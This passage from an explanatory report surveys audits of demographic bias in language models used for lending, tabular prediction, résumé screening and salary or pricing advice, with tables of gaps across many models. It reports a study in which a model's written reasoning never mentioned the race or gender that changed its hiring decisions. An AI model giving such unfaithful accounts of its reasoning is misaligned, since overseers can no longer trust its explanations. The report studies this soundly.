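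Telling the model that the examples were in no particular order reduced the error only to 1.26. With 500 examples, the same instruction slightly increased the error. Fine-tuning the model on all 4,000 rows made it far more accurate and almost insensitive to variable names, but switching from sentences to JSON still changed its error by up to 24 percent. Llama 3 8B was steadier, with no change above 10 percent. It attended more to the examples and variables at the beginning and end of the prompt than to those in the middle, which may explain part of the problem.

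The experiment shows that renaming a column can substantially change a model's predictions. An audit of a lending model therefore applies only to the format the auditor tested, and the lender should repeat it after changing the template. The experiment can't show that formatting harms one group more than another, because its data didn't describe people.

### Larger gaps than conventional classifiers in 2023

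Much of the research on fairness in this area builds on *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-3.5 with two conventional classifiers, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) and a small neural network. GPT-3.5 was the only language model tested, and OpenAI has since replaced it many times. The datasets include Adult, 1994 US census data used to predict who earned more than $50,000, and COMPAS, criminal records used to predict who would reoffend within two years.

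The table again shows equal opportunity gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means the model correctly gave the favorable prediction more often to men than to women, or to non-Black defendants than to Black defendants.

| | Adult: gap | Adult: accuracy (women, men) | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: accuracy (Black, other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 48 | 90%, 74% | 33 | 66%, 66% |
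| GPT-3.5, 50 examples | 27 | 90%, 78% | 21 | 63%, 64% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples with flipped answers | −4 | 68%, 61% | −8 | 48%, 41% |
| Neural network | 12 | 92%, 82% | 20 | 67%, 66% |

Without examples, GPT-3.5 recognized 84 percent of the men who earned more than $50,000 but only 36 percent of the women who did. It still classified about 90 percent of the women correctly, a higher share than for men, because few women earned that much and it predicted a low income for nearly all of them.

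Deleting the sex column cut the gap on Adult from 48 points to 27. Removing that column couldn't remove all information about sex, because the table also has a "relationship" column with values such as "husband" and "wife". On COMPAS, deleting the race column cut the gap from 33 points to 16.

Fifty solved examples also helped, and on COMPAS they brought GPT-3.5 about level with the neural network. The claim that language models had larger gaps therefore rests mainly on Adult and on prompts without examples. A third dataset, German Credit, added little evidence because GPT-3.5 called almost everyone a good risk when it had no examples.

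The researchers then flipped the answers in the examples, so that a person with a high income was labeled as having a low one and vice versa. The gaps nearly vanished, but on COMPAS, accuracy fell below that of a coin toss, and predictions that bad will often show a small gap simply because they no longer track the real outcomes. The researchers therefore overstate the result when they take it as further evidence that the bias comes from inside the model. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the whole training set worked better, reducing the gap on Adult to 7 points, less than the neural network's, while keeping accuracy high.

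### Better examples and explicit fairness rules

Later work found ways to narrow the gaps with fewer drawbacks. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave the model examples in the prompt of people similar to each test person and of the same gender, labeled with the model's own earlier predictions. They then varied the share of favorable examples, separately for men and women, until the model gave both groups favorable predictions at similar rates.

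Their measure is equivalent to the adverse impact ratio, so 1 means equal rates. For Mistral 7B on Adult, this ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.93, while accuracy fell from 83 to 80 percent. A conventional classifier with a built-in fairness constraint reached a ratio of 0.57 and 76 percent accuracy, though it was trained on only 50 rows. These results are somewhat optimistic because the team chose settings partly by checking the ratio on the test data. The method also requires each applicant's gender and gives the model different examples for men and women, which would be hard to defend under American credit law.

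Simply including equal numbers of men and women in the examples is less effective. Azime and colleagues added two to eight gender-balanced examples to their loan prompts. This improved F1 scores by 5 to 60 percent, mostly from the first two examples. The effect on fairness was erratic, and with eight examples, some formats produced equal opportunity gaps of more than 10 points on the Ghanaian data.

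Another approach is to state a fairness rule in the prompt, but a model judging one applicant at a time has no information about its decisions on the others. *Few-Shot Fairness* (Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues, 2024), since revised to cover GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small, therefore presented people in batches of 12. It repeated each batch in five different orders and took a majority vote, since a person's place in the list could affect the answer.

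The rules made predictions slightly fairer but much less accurate. On Adult, without examples, the two groups' rates of favorable predictions were within 20 points of each other in 66 percent of batches, up from 61 percent. Across all three datasets, average accuracy without examples fell from 68 percent to about 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Accuracy dropped in all 72 comparisons.

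### Inherited gaps and added gaps

A model can inherit a gap between groups from the data or add one through its own associations. The Ghanaian loan data could pass on an existing gap between men and women because its "correct" answers record whether a bank granted the requested amount. If the banks favored men, an accurate model will too. The equal opportunity gap won't reveal this problem because the banks' decisions define who counts as qualified.

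A model can inherit gaps without any knowledge of language. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, studied models built for tables. One, TabPFN, learns from millions of artificial tables instead of text, then makes predictions from example rows without further training. On Adult it was 86 percent accurate, compared with 76 percent for the language model Llama 2 13B. Its demographic parity gap was 17 points, slightly larger than the language model's 14. Balancing the groups in the example rows made little difference. Choosing rows in which the sensitive attribute was hard to guess from the other columns cut the gap to about 6 points, but accuracy fell to 82 percent.

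TabPFN is also steadier than a general language model. In the experiment by Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, irrelevant changes altered its average error by less than 4 percent.

Comparing a language model with a conventional classifier shows roughly how much bias the language model adds. On Adult, the neural network's 12-point gap must have come from the data or from how the network learned it. GPT-3.5's gap was 36 points larger, and most of that excess is hard to attribute to the table. The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in accuracy and in how readily they predict a high income. A prompt without examples also doesn't guarantee that the data is new to the model, since its training text probably included datasets as old and popular as Adult.

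A matched-pair audit, like the mortgage experiment, is the cleanest way to isolate what the model adds. *MASCA* (2025), which describes a credit-assessment system built from several language models, switched the applicant's gender from male to female in 115 records. The outcome changed in 14 of them, and accuracy fell from 65 to 58 percent. These figures imply that 11 answers went from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, but they don't show how many applicants lost a loan when listed as female.

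Chhikara and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models by placing both versions of a person in the same prompt. Without a fairness rule or examples, the models gave the two versions the same answer in only 62 percent of pairs on Adult and 71 percent on COMPAS. With an instruction to treat them alike, agreement rose to 99 and 100 percent. This improvement may not carry over to ordinary use, where the model sees only one version of each person. The Adult pairs are also imperfect, because switching only the sex column turns a male husband into a female husband, and a model may react to the contradiction.

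Matched pairs still miss bias that works through other columns, such as part-time status. To find it, an auditor can also alter the suspect column, or compare the weight the model gives that column with how strongly it predicts real outcomes.

### Housing predictions from casenotes

Many organizations keep written notes alongside their tables, and these notes could add their own bias. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) tested language models on the records of 471 people whom a nonprofit had met through street outreach. The models predicted the best housing each person would reach by 2021, on a four-level scale from staying on the streets to permanent supportive housing. Some prompts included a summary of the outreach workers' notes.

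The gap in this table is the average distance, in percentage points, between a group's accuracy and overall accuracy. It covers both race and gender.

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61% | 7.1 |
| Llama 70B, not fine-tuned | 23% | 1.2 |
| Llama 70B, not fine-tuned, with notes | 31% | 3.9 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70% | 7.1 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned, with notes | 69% | 2.1 |

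The model with the smallest gap was no more accurate than picking one of the four levels at random. Among the useful models, the fine-tuned one with notes looks best, since it was more accurate than the random forest and had a much smaller gap. But the test set had only about 70 people, and men outnumbered women by roughly four to one, so the result could depend on a few women. When the researchers also pointed this model to each person's best housing before 2019, accuracy stayed the same, but the largest gap for any group and housing level rose from 10 points to 47.

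Lee and colleagues conclude that the notes added no bias beyond what was already in the table. They limit this conclusion to short, heavily redacted notes like theirs, and longer accounts of a person's life might well have a different effect. Leaving race and gender out of the prompts didn't consistently improve accuracy or fairness. They didn't report switching a client's race or gender within a record, so their audit can't separate bias the models added from bias already in the data after decades of unequal access to housing.

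## Résumé screening across model generations

Language models can differ in which demographic groups they favor when screening résumés. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, which they date to 2023, advanced applicants with white-sounding names more often than identical applicants with Black-sounding names. None of the 13 later models they tested clearly did so. Most favored Black-sounding names and women, usually by about a percentage point or less.

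In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to a Reuters report that Gao and colleagues cite. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated.

### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs each

The audit copies the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, with a model in place of the employer. It uses 6,006 real entry-level job postings and four matched pairs of invented applicants for each. The prompt tells the model to act as a hiring manager and decide, yes or no, whether to offer a phone interview.

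GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs only the white-named applicant got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named one did. The yes rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for white-named applicants (a difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024).

McNemar's test shows how easily chance could produce such an uneven split. If the names made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favor each side. With *b* and *c* standing for the two counts, the test statistic is

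(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would push this figure above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so a value of 186 would be extremely unlikely by chance. The test treats every pair as independent, but four pairs share each posting. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

In the next table, positive gaps favor white-sounding names or men, and negative gaps favor Black-sounding names or women. The gender test used 48,048 pairs per model.

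| Model | Yes rate in race test | Only white name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
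| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
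| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Nine of the 13 later models had a statistically significant race gap, always in favor of Black-sounding names. Two of those gaps, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four models had race gaps of 0.35 points or less, which are indistinguishable from zero. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favored women, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gender gap.

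OpenAI's models moved from favoring white names and men (GPT-3.5-turbo) to favoring Black names and women (GPT-4o-mini), and then to near balance (GPT-5.4-mini). The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's race gap runs from −0.48 to +0.21 points, so the gap would pass an equivalence test with a margin of half a point.

A name can affect decisions about individual applicants even when the average difference between groups is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo, but its split decisions favored each group about equally often. GPT-oss-120b was even less stable. It advanced few people, and in about six out of ten pairs where it advanced anyone, it advanced only one of two otherwise identical applicants. Some of these splits may be random variation between runs, which Gao and colleagues didn't measure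 separately. GPT-oss-120b also advanced 13 percent of applicants in the race test but 45 percent in the gender test, an unexplained difference that makes its results harder to trust.

GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is almost the same size as the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. But those employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 percent. Its gap therefore appears mainly in the rejection rates, which were roughly 8 percent for white-named applicants and 10 percent for Black-named ones.

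### Three audits of GPT-3.5, three answers

The reversal depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023 in the audit, and other researchers have found different biases in GPT-3.5. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had it score about 361,000 generated résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned qualifications and names at random, so that differences in qualifications would average out, instead of copying each résumé under several names. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

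A Black-sounding name raised women's scores by about 0.16 points and lowered men's by 0.30. Comparing Black and white applicants without separating them by gender would hide most of this, because the two effects average out to a racial gap of only 0.07 points.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average drop of 0.30 points could mean that about 6 percent of Black men lost 5 points and the rest lost nothing. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would qualify. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than white men's, while white women's would be 1.4 points higher and Black women's 1.7 points higher.

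An, Huang and colleagues' 2025 version added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers' VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than white men. The penalty for Black men therefore also appears in models newer than GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues calculated race gaps for men and women together, so an advantage for Black women could conceal a penalty for Black men in their results too.

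Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and most of the other models they tested rated female job applicants moderately higher than male ones, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. They started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of video interviews, and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. The model summarized the applicant's strengths and weaknesses and then gave a hiring rating from 1 to 5. In a supplement covering 11 models, Gaebler and colleagues report that these rating gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest changes when only applicants with the top ratings are hired.

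| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Applications | Output | Women compared with men | Black compared with white applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Short matched profiles | Yes or no | Fewer yeses | Fewer yeses |
| An and colleagues | Generated résumés with random names | 0 to 100 | Higher | Lower for men, higher for women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real teaching applications in several versions | 1 to 5 | Higher | Higher |

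The audits may disagree because they test different parts of the applicant pool. GPT-3.5 said yes 91 percent of the time in Gao and colleagues' test, so that test mainly shows how it treats the weakest applications. The cutoff of 80 and the top teaching rating show how it treats strong ones. A model that counted a Black-sounding name against weak applicants and in favor of strong ones could produce both results. This is only a conjecture, because the audits also differ in their jobs, names and amount of detail.

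Further tests by Gaebler and colleagues make some other explanations less likely. GPT-3.5 still favored women and minorities when the researchers left out the interviews, skipped the written summary, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

The exact release may also matter. Gaebler and colleagues used a GPT-3.5 version from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023 and give no version number. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé studies that disagreed even though both used the June 2023 version. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found neither.

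Tools that search a résumé database rank documents by similarity instead of asking a chatbot for a judgment. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a simulation in which some of these tools discriminated, especially against Black men. By contrast, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 planned comparisons in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of hiring, lending and medical triage remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

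There is fairly strong evidence that many recent models give women a small advantage. The evidence on race is more mixed, and it's doubtful that models as a group switched from favoring white applicants to favoring Black ones around 2024.

### Did post-training cause the change?

A model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. Post-training is the work developers do on it after that, including instruction tuning and training on people's ratings of its answers. All three research groups suggest that developers overcorrected for bias against women and minorities, but their audits don't test this. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this a hypothesis in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*.

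Gao and colleagues point to the changes within model families, but newer models also differ from older ones in size and training data. GPT-3.5-turbo had itself gone through post-training, so whether a model had post-training can't explain why its successors behave differently. The researchers also observe that models favoring Black names tend to favor women, as might be expected if post-training caused both. Across the 13 models with both figures, the correlation is about 0.31. Without GPT-3.5-turbo, it is about −0.07, so the later models show no such tendency.

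A stronger test compares the same model before and after post-training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, did this with ten models, using candidate profiles that stated gender, race and disability outright. Their figures imply the following advantages and penalties in hiring rates, compared with otherwise identical candidates:

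| Candidate | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +3% | +13% |
| Black | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled | −3% | −8% |

The base models slightly favored women and Black candidates, and post-training greatly increased that advantage. It also increased the penalty for disabled candidates. The training data for one model family, Olmo 3, is public, and its safety examples discuss the treatment of disabled people less often than the treatment of women or racial minorities. This may help explain why post-training affected the groups differently, but it doesn't prove the cause.

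Part of the increase comes from models becoming more decisive in general. The base models barely responded to qualifications, so their choices were close to random and could show little bias. Post-training multiplied the weight on gender and race by about five, but it also multiplied the weight on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. The influence of gender and race relative to qualifications therefore grew by much less than a factor of five.

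Post-training doesn't favor every legally protected group. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten open models with their base versions, using names and college graduation dates as demographic cues. Post-training lowered the callback rate of applicants over 45 by 3.6 percentage points relative to those under 35, and the relative rate fell in eight of the ten models. In Olmo 3, the extra age bias appeared during training on example answers, the stage that most improved the model's choice of qualified applicants. Removing that stage would therefore remove much of the model's usefulness for screening.

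The models also agreed with one another much more after post-training. The share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. An applicant turned down by one employer can usually try another, but this helps less if the other employer's model makes the same choice.

These comparisons are good evidence that post-training can create or enlarge demographic effects in hiring. They don't explain GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names, because neither experiment compared that model with its base model.

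### Company details and hiring quotas

A model can also look fair in a simple test but show large gaps between groups when the prompt resembles a real job opening. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first changed the names on real résumés from IT workers to signal race and gender. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In this simple setting, the gaps were close to zero, as in earlier research.

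The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. When given Meta's details and limited to a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all settings, the largest gap in interview rates was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 with a single instruction. Every gap favored Black applicants over white ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

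Meta's description contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged these choices. Removing those phrases left gaps of similar size. Details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction, so Meta's wording isn't the whole explanation.

When the prompt included Meta's details, asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering eliminated the racial gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. For this test the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. An employer that adds a quota after testing a screening prompt could therefore introduce a bias that the test didn't find.

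The models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and the reasoning never mentioned either. Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem with religion in loan decisions, although the reasoning there occasionally mentioned religion.

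College names also produced racial gaps. The researchers added membership in a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés, naming either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favored applicants linked to the historically Black colleges. As in Cook and Kazinnik's test with universities, race may not be the only reason.

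The anti-bias instructions didn't eliminate the gaps. The main comparisons always included these instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they reduced or increased the gaps. The experiment also doesn't closely match ordinary hiring, because the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, which left the model with fewer relevant reasons for choosing someone.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

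Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal representations. At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, which they treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. They found one direction in that space that corresponds to race and another that corresponds to gender, then moved every applicant's representation to a neutral position along both.

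To find the race direction, they ran prompts that differed in the stated or implied race and averaged the model's activity for each group. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scaled the whole list to length one. Call this direction *u*. The neutral position, *m*, is halfway between the two groups' average positions along it. For any new activity *v*, the edit is

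v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

The term v · u measures how far the activity lies along the race direction. Suppose the white average is 5 and the Black average is 1, so the midpoint is 3. If the activity measures 4.6 for one applicant and 1.2 for another, the edit moves both to 3 and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. The researchers made the same correction for gender and applied both at every token and layer.

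They did this with four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5 points. The directions came from a separate set of synthetic decision prompts, but they worked on real résumés. They also greatly reduced the gaps caused by college names, which is evidence that race had contributed to those gaps.

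In settings that were already fair, the edit changed average interview acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.71 points for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler method that set the race and gender directions to zero badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

This result is better than Cook and Kazinnik's in lending, where a similar method reduced the gaps by about a third on average. The résumé result covers only Black and white applicants, and men and women. To use the method, an employer also needs access to the model's internal activity, which ordinary customers of commercial services don't have.

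### Whether the better applicant wins

A model that screens résumés needs to recognize the better application as well as treat candidates equally. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They created pairs of résumés in which one candidate had one, two or three more relevant qualifications than the other, and nine models could choose a candidate or decline to choose. The models also judged pairs with equal qualifications, for which declining was the correct answer.

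Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 87 to 93 percent of pairs that differed by one qualification, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so in 83 to 90 percent, and GPT-4o-mini in only 50 to 59 percent. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right at least 98 percent of the time. For most models, most mistakes were failures to choose, which a recruiter can catch more easily than a confident choice of the weaker candidate.

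When qualifications differed, the models overrated candidates of different races and genders at similar rates, but the differences between groups were larger when candidates were equally qualified. When résumés listed awards or memberships that stated race and gender, the models wrongly picked a white man over an equal candidate 14 percent of the time, compared with an average of 24 percent for the other groups. When the researchers removed the option to decline, the models generally selected white men least often, though GPT-5 treated the groups almost equally.

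Race and gender therefore seem to work partly as tie-breakers in these comparisons. A test with only equally qualified candidates will exaggerate how much race and gender matter in a pool where one applicant is clearly better. But when a job attracts many similar applicants, race or gender can decide who gets an interview.

A test that records only yes-or-no decisions can also miss changes that a score would reveal. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four open models 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every résumé version, but the average score it gave fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three preferred ones.

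Roy and colleagues then compared surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other Indian surnames. They found no statistically significant average effect on scores or shortlisting, but individual scores sometimes differed greatly. For an orthopedic surgeon's job, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave "Rahul Damor" 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70 on the same weakened résumé, although both had scored 72 on the original. In another case, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave "Sneha Yadav" 78 and "Sneha Jha" 55; the researchers had classed Yadav as a protected-group surname.

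These examples show that a recruiter can't rely on a small average gap when judging one person's score. The researchers found them by searching the results afterward, so they don't show how common such differences are or whether caste caused the differences.

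## Salaries, prices and insurance claims

Bias in a model's suggested salary, price or insurance payment is easier to interpret than bias in a résumé score because it can be measured in money. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), a large recent test from India, gave nine models requests for pay and pricing advice that differed only in one detail, such as the user's caste, religion or home region. The answers to two such requests differed by 20.2 percent on average. This is the average size of the gap, regardless of which group got the higher answer, so it doesn't mean that the models quoted disadvantaged groups a fifth less.

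### Pay and pricing advice in India

The benchmark contains 39,150 prompts from imaginary computer science graduates, software engineers and freelance developers. They ask for four kinds of figures:

- the starting salary a graduate should expect
- the percentage raise an engineer should expect
- the counter-offer an engineer should make after a job offer
- the price a freelancer should charge for a website, an app or similar work

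Most prompts open with a short statement of identity, such as "I am a Dalit" or "I am from a village". The rest of the prompt gives fixed details, such as the user's university and grades, or their employer and last appraisal. In half of the pricing prompts, the customer's identity varies instead of the freelancer's. The prompts use 87 identities across six categories: caste, religion, region, gender, disability, and urban or rural location. Every prompt exists in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common online. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero and switched off written reasoning where they could.

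For two answers, A and B, the gap is

gap = |A − B| ÷ ((A + B) ÷ 2) × 100

If a model suggests 1,000,000 rupees to one user and 1,200,000 to another, the gap is 200,000 divided by the average of the two, 1,100,000, or 18.2 percent. Nair and colleagues calculated this for every pair of identities on the same axis, keeping the profile, question and language the same, and then averaged the results for each model. The 20.2 percent is the plain average of the nine models' figures, which range from 8.1 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9 percent for Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India.

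The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so the average can't show who benefits. Suppose a model gives a Brahmin user 18.2 percent more than a Dalit user in half of the prompts and 18.2 percent less in the other half. The average gap is still 18.2 percent, although neither user does better overall.

The average also depends heavily on caste and region, which have the most identities. The 87 identities form 852 pairs, of which 435 compare two regions and 276 compare two castes. Only 10 compare genders, and only one of those compares a man with a woman. Much of the average therefore comes from comparisons such as Tamil with Punjabi, where neither group is obviously the disadvantaged one.

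Questions about raises also inflate the figure. They make up 36 percent of the comparisons, and the models answer them with a percentage instead of an amount of money. Raises of 8 percent for one user and 10 percent for another on the same salary count as a gap of 22 percent, but the resulting salaries differ by less than 2 percent.

Some of the gap may have little to do with identity. Replacing "I am Hindu" with "I am Jain" also changes the wording, and models can respond to irrelevant changes in wording. The gap between two runs of the same prompt, or between prompts that open with trivial facts such as being left-handed, would help show how large this background variation is. The results suggest that it is large, because the six axes have similar gaps, and it would be surprising if every social division in India affected pay advice about equally. In English, the average gap across the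 nine models ranges only from 19 percent for caste to 22 percent for urban or rural location.

### Who gets the higher figure

To check whether the same identities consistently received more, Nair and colleagues ranked the identities on each axis by amount, once for each profile and wording. They calculated Kendall's W, which measures how closely the rankings agree. It equals 1 if every ranking is identical, and random rankings would give roughly 0.01 to 0.06 here.

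| Model | Average gap | English pairs more than 10% apart | Agreement between English rankings (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 25% | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 32% | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.5% | 27% | 0.21 |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.5% | 43% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 52% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.5% | 64% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7% | 49% | 0.11 |
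| Sarvam 105B | 37.9% | 78% | 0.12 |

The rankings agree only slightly more than chance would explain. The two models with the largest gaps, Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2, also have the least consistent rankings, so their gaps look more like instability than a steady preference for certain groups. Claude Opus 4.7 has much smaller gaps but favors the same identities more often, especially in Hinglish, where its W is 0.34.

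For most models, the gaps were largest between urban and rural locations, usually with disability close behind. The rankings of groups were also most consistent for these two traits. Models often recommended charging customers from the biggest cities more than customers from villages. Several models gave higher figures to users who said they had no disability than to users with an intellectual disability.

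On other axes, the favored group depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Jains relatively high figures and Muslims, Christians and Sikhs relatively low ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 treated the religions much alike. Kimi K2.5 favored non-binary users and gave men lower figures, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave men higher figures than women or non-binary users.

The language and wording of the question also affect the results. Switching from English to Hinglish reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's average gap from 14.3 to 9.3 percent but raised DeepSeek V3.2's from 26.7 to 38.7 percent. Even asking what salary to "aim for" instead of what to "expect" could reorder the groups.

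When the models estimated salaries and raises, identity rarely changed which profiles they rated as stronger. It did so more often for counter-offers and freelance prices. An engineer's identity could therefore affect whether a model recommended a higher counter-offer for one job than for another.

Adding "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the salary prompts reduced the gaps for most models, for example from 46.8 to 34.9 percent for Sarvam 105B in English, but widened GLM 5.1's gaps in both languages. Because the measure ignores the direction of a gap, a smaller gap could mean only that the model's answers became more consistent.

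### Salary advice after an ordinary conversation

People asking about pay seldom begin by stating their caste or religion, but a model may pick up clues from the rest of the chat. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested this with 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They added a salary question to the end of each conversation and gave the full text to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Each of the 100 questions described a job offer and the user's qualifications, then asked, "What starting yearly salary should I ask for?"

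A regression showed that the models recommended lower salaries, on average, to non-white users than to white users, and to older users than to younger ones. Llama 3 recommended more to women than to men, and Qwen3 recommended more to non-binary users than to men. The largest average difference by ethnicity or gender was just over $400 a year.

That is 0.4 percent of a $100,000 salary, but as with résumé scores, a small average could hide larger losses for a few users. The result can't be compared directly with the 20.2 percent in RupeeBias, because increases and decreases cancel out in this average.

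Kearney and colleagues show that the earlier conversation can affect salary advice. Using these conversations makes the test realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell which part of a conversation has this effect. Participants wrote about different things, and some may have stated their identity outright. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, and the comparison by ethnicity didn't adjust for region. A lower figure for Black users could therefore reflect signs that they lived in a country with lower wages, even though the question named an American city.

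### Opening offers from GPT-4

Earlier models showed much larger gaps when the prompt contained little information. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025; first released in 2024) used 42 prompts, covering 14 situations at three levels of detail each. The situations involved purchases, salaries, chess, elections and sports. The study ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names associated with Black or white men or women.

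In the purchase prompts, the user wants to buy something from the named person and asks what to offer first. In the hiring prompts, the user is an employer deciding on an initial salary. These are GPT-4's average answers, with the larger amounts rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Prompt | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, no details | $61 | $86 | $81 | $226 |
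| Bicycle, model and year | $336 | $340 | $332 | $351 |
| Bicycle, $500 guide price added | $393 | $394 | $394 | $396 |
| House, no details | $320,000 | $384,000 | $336,000 | $361,000 |
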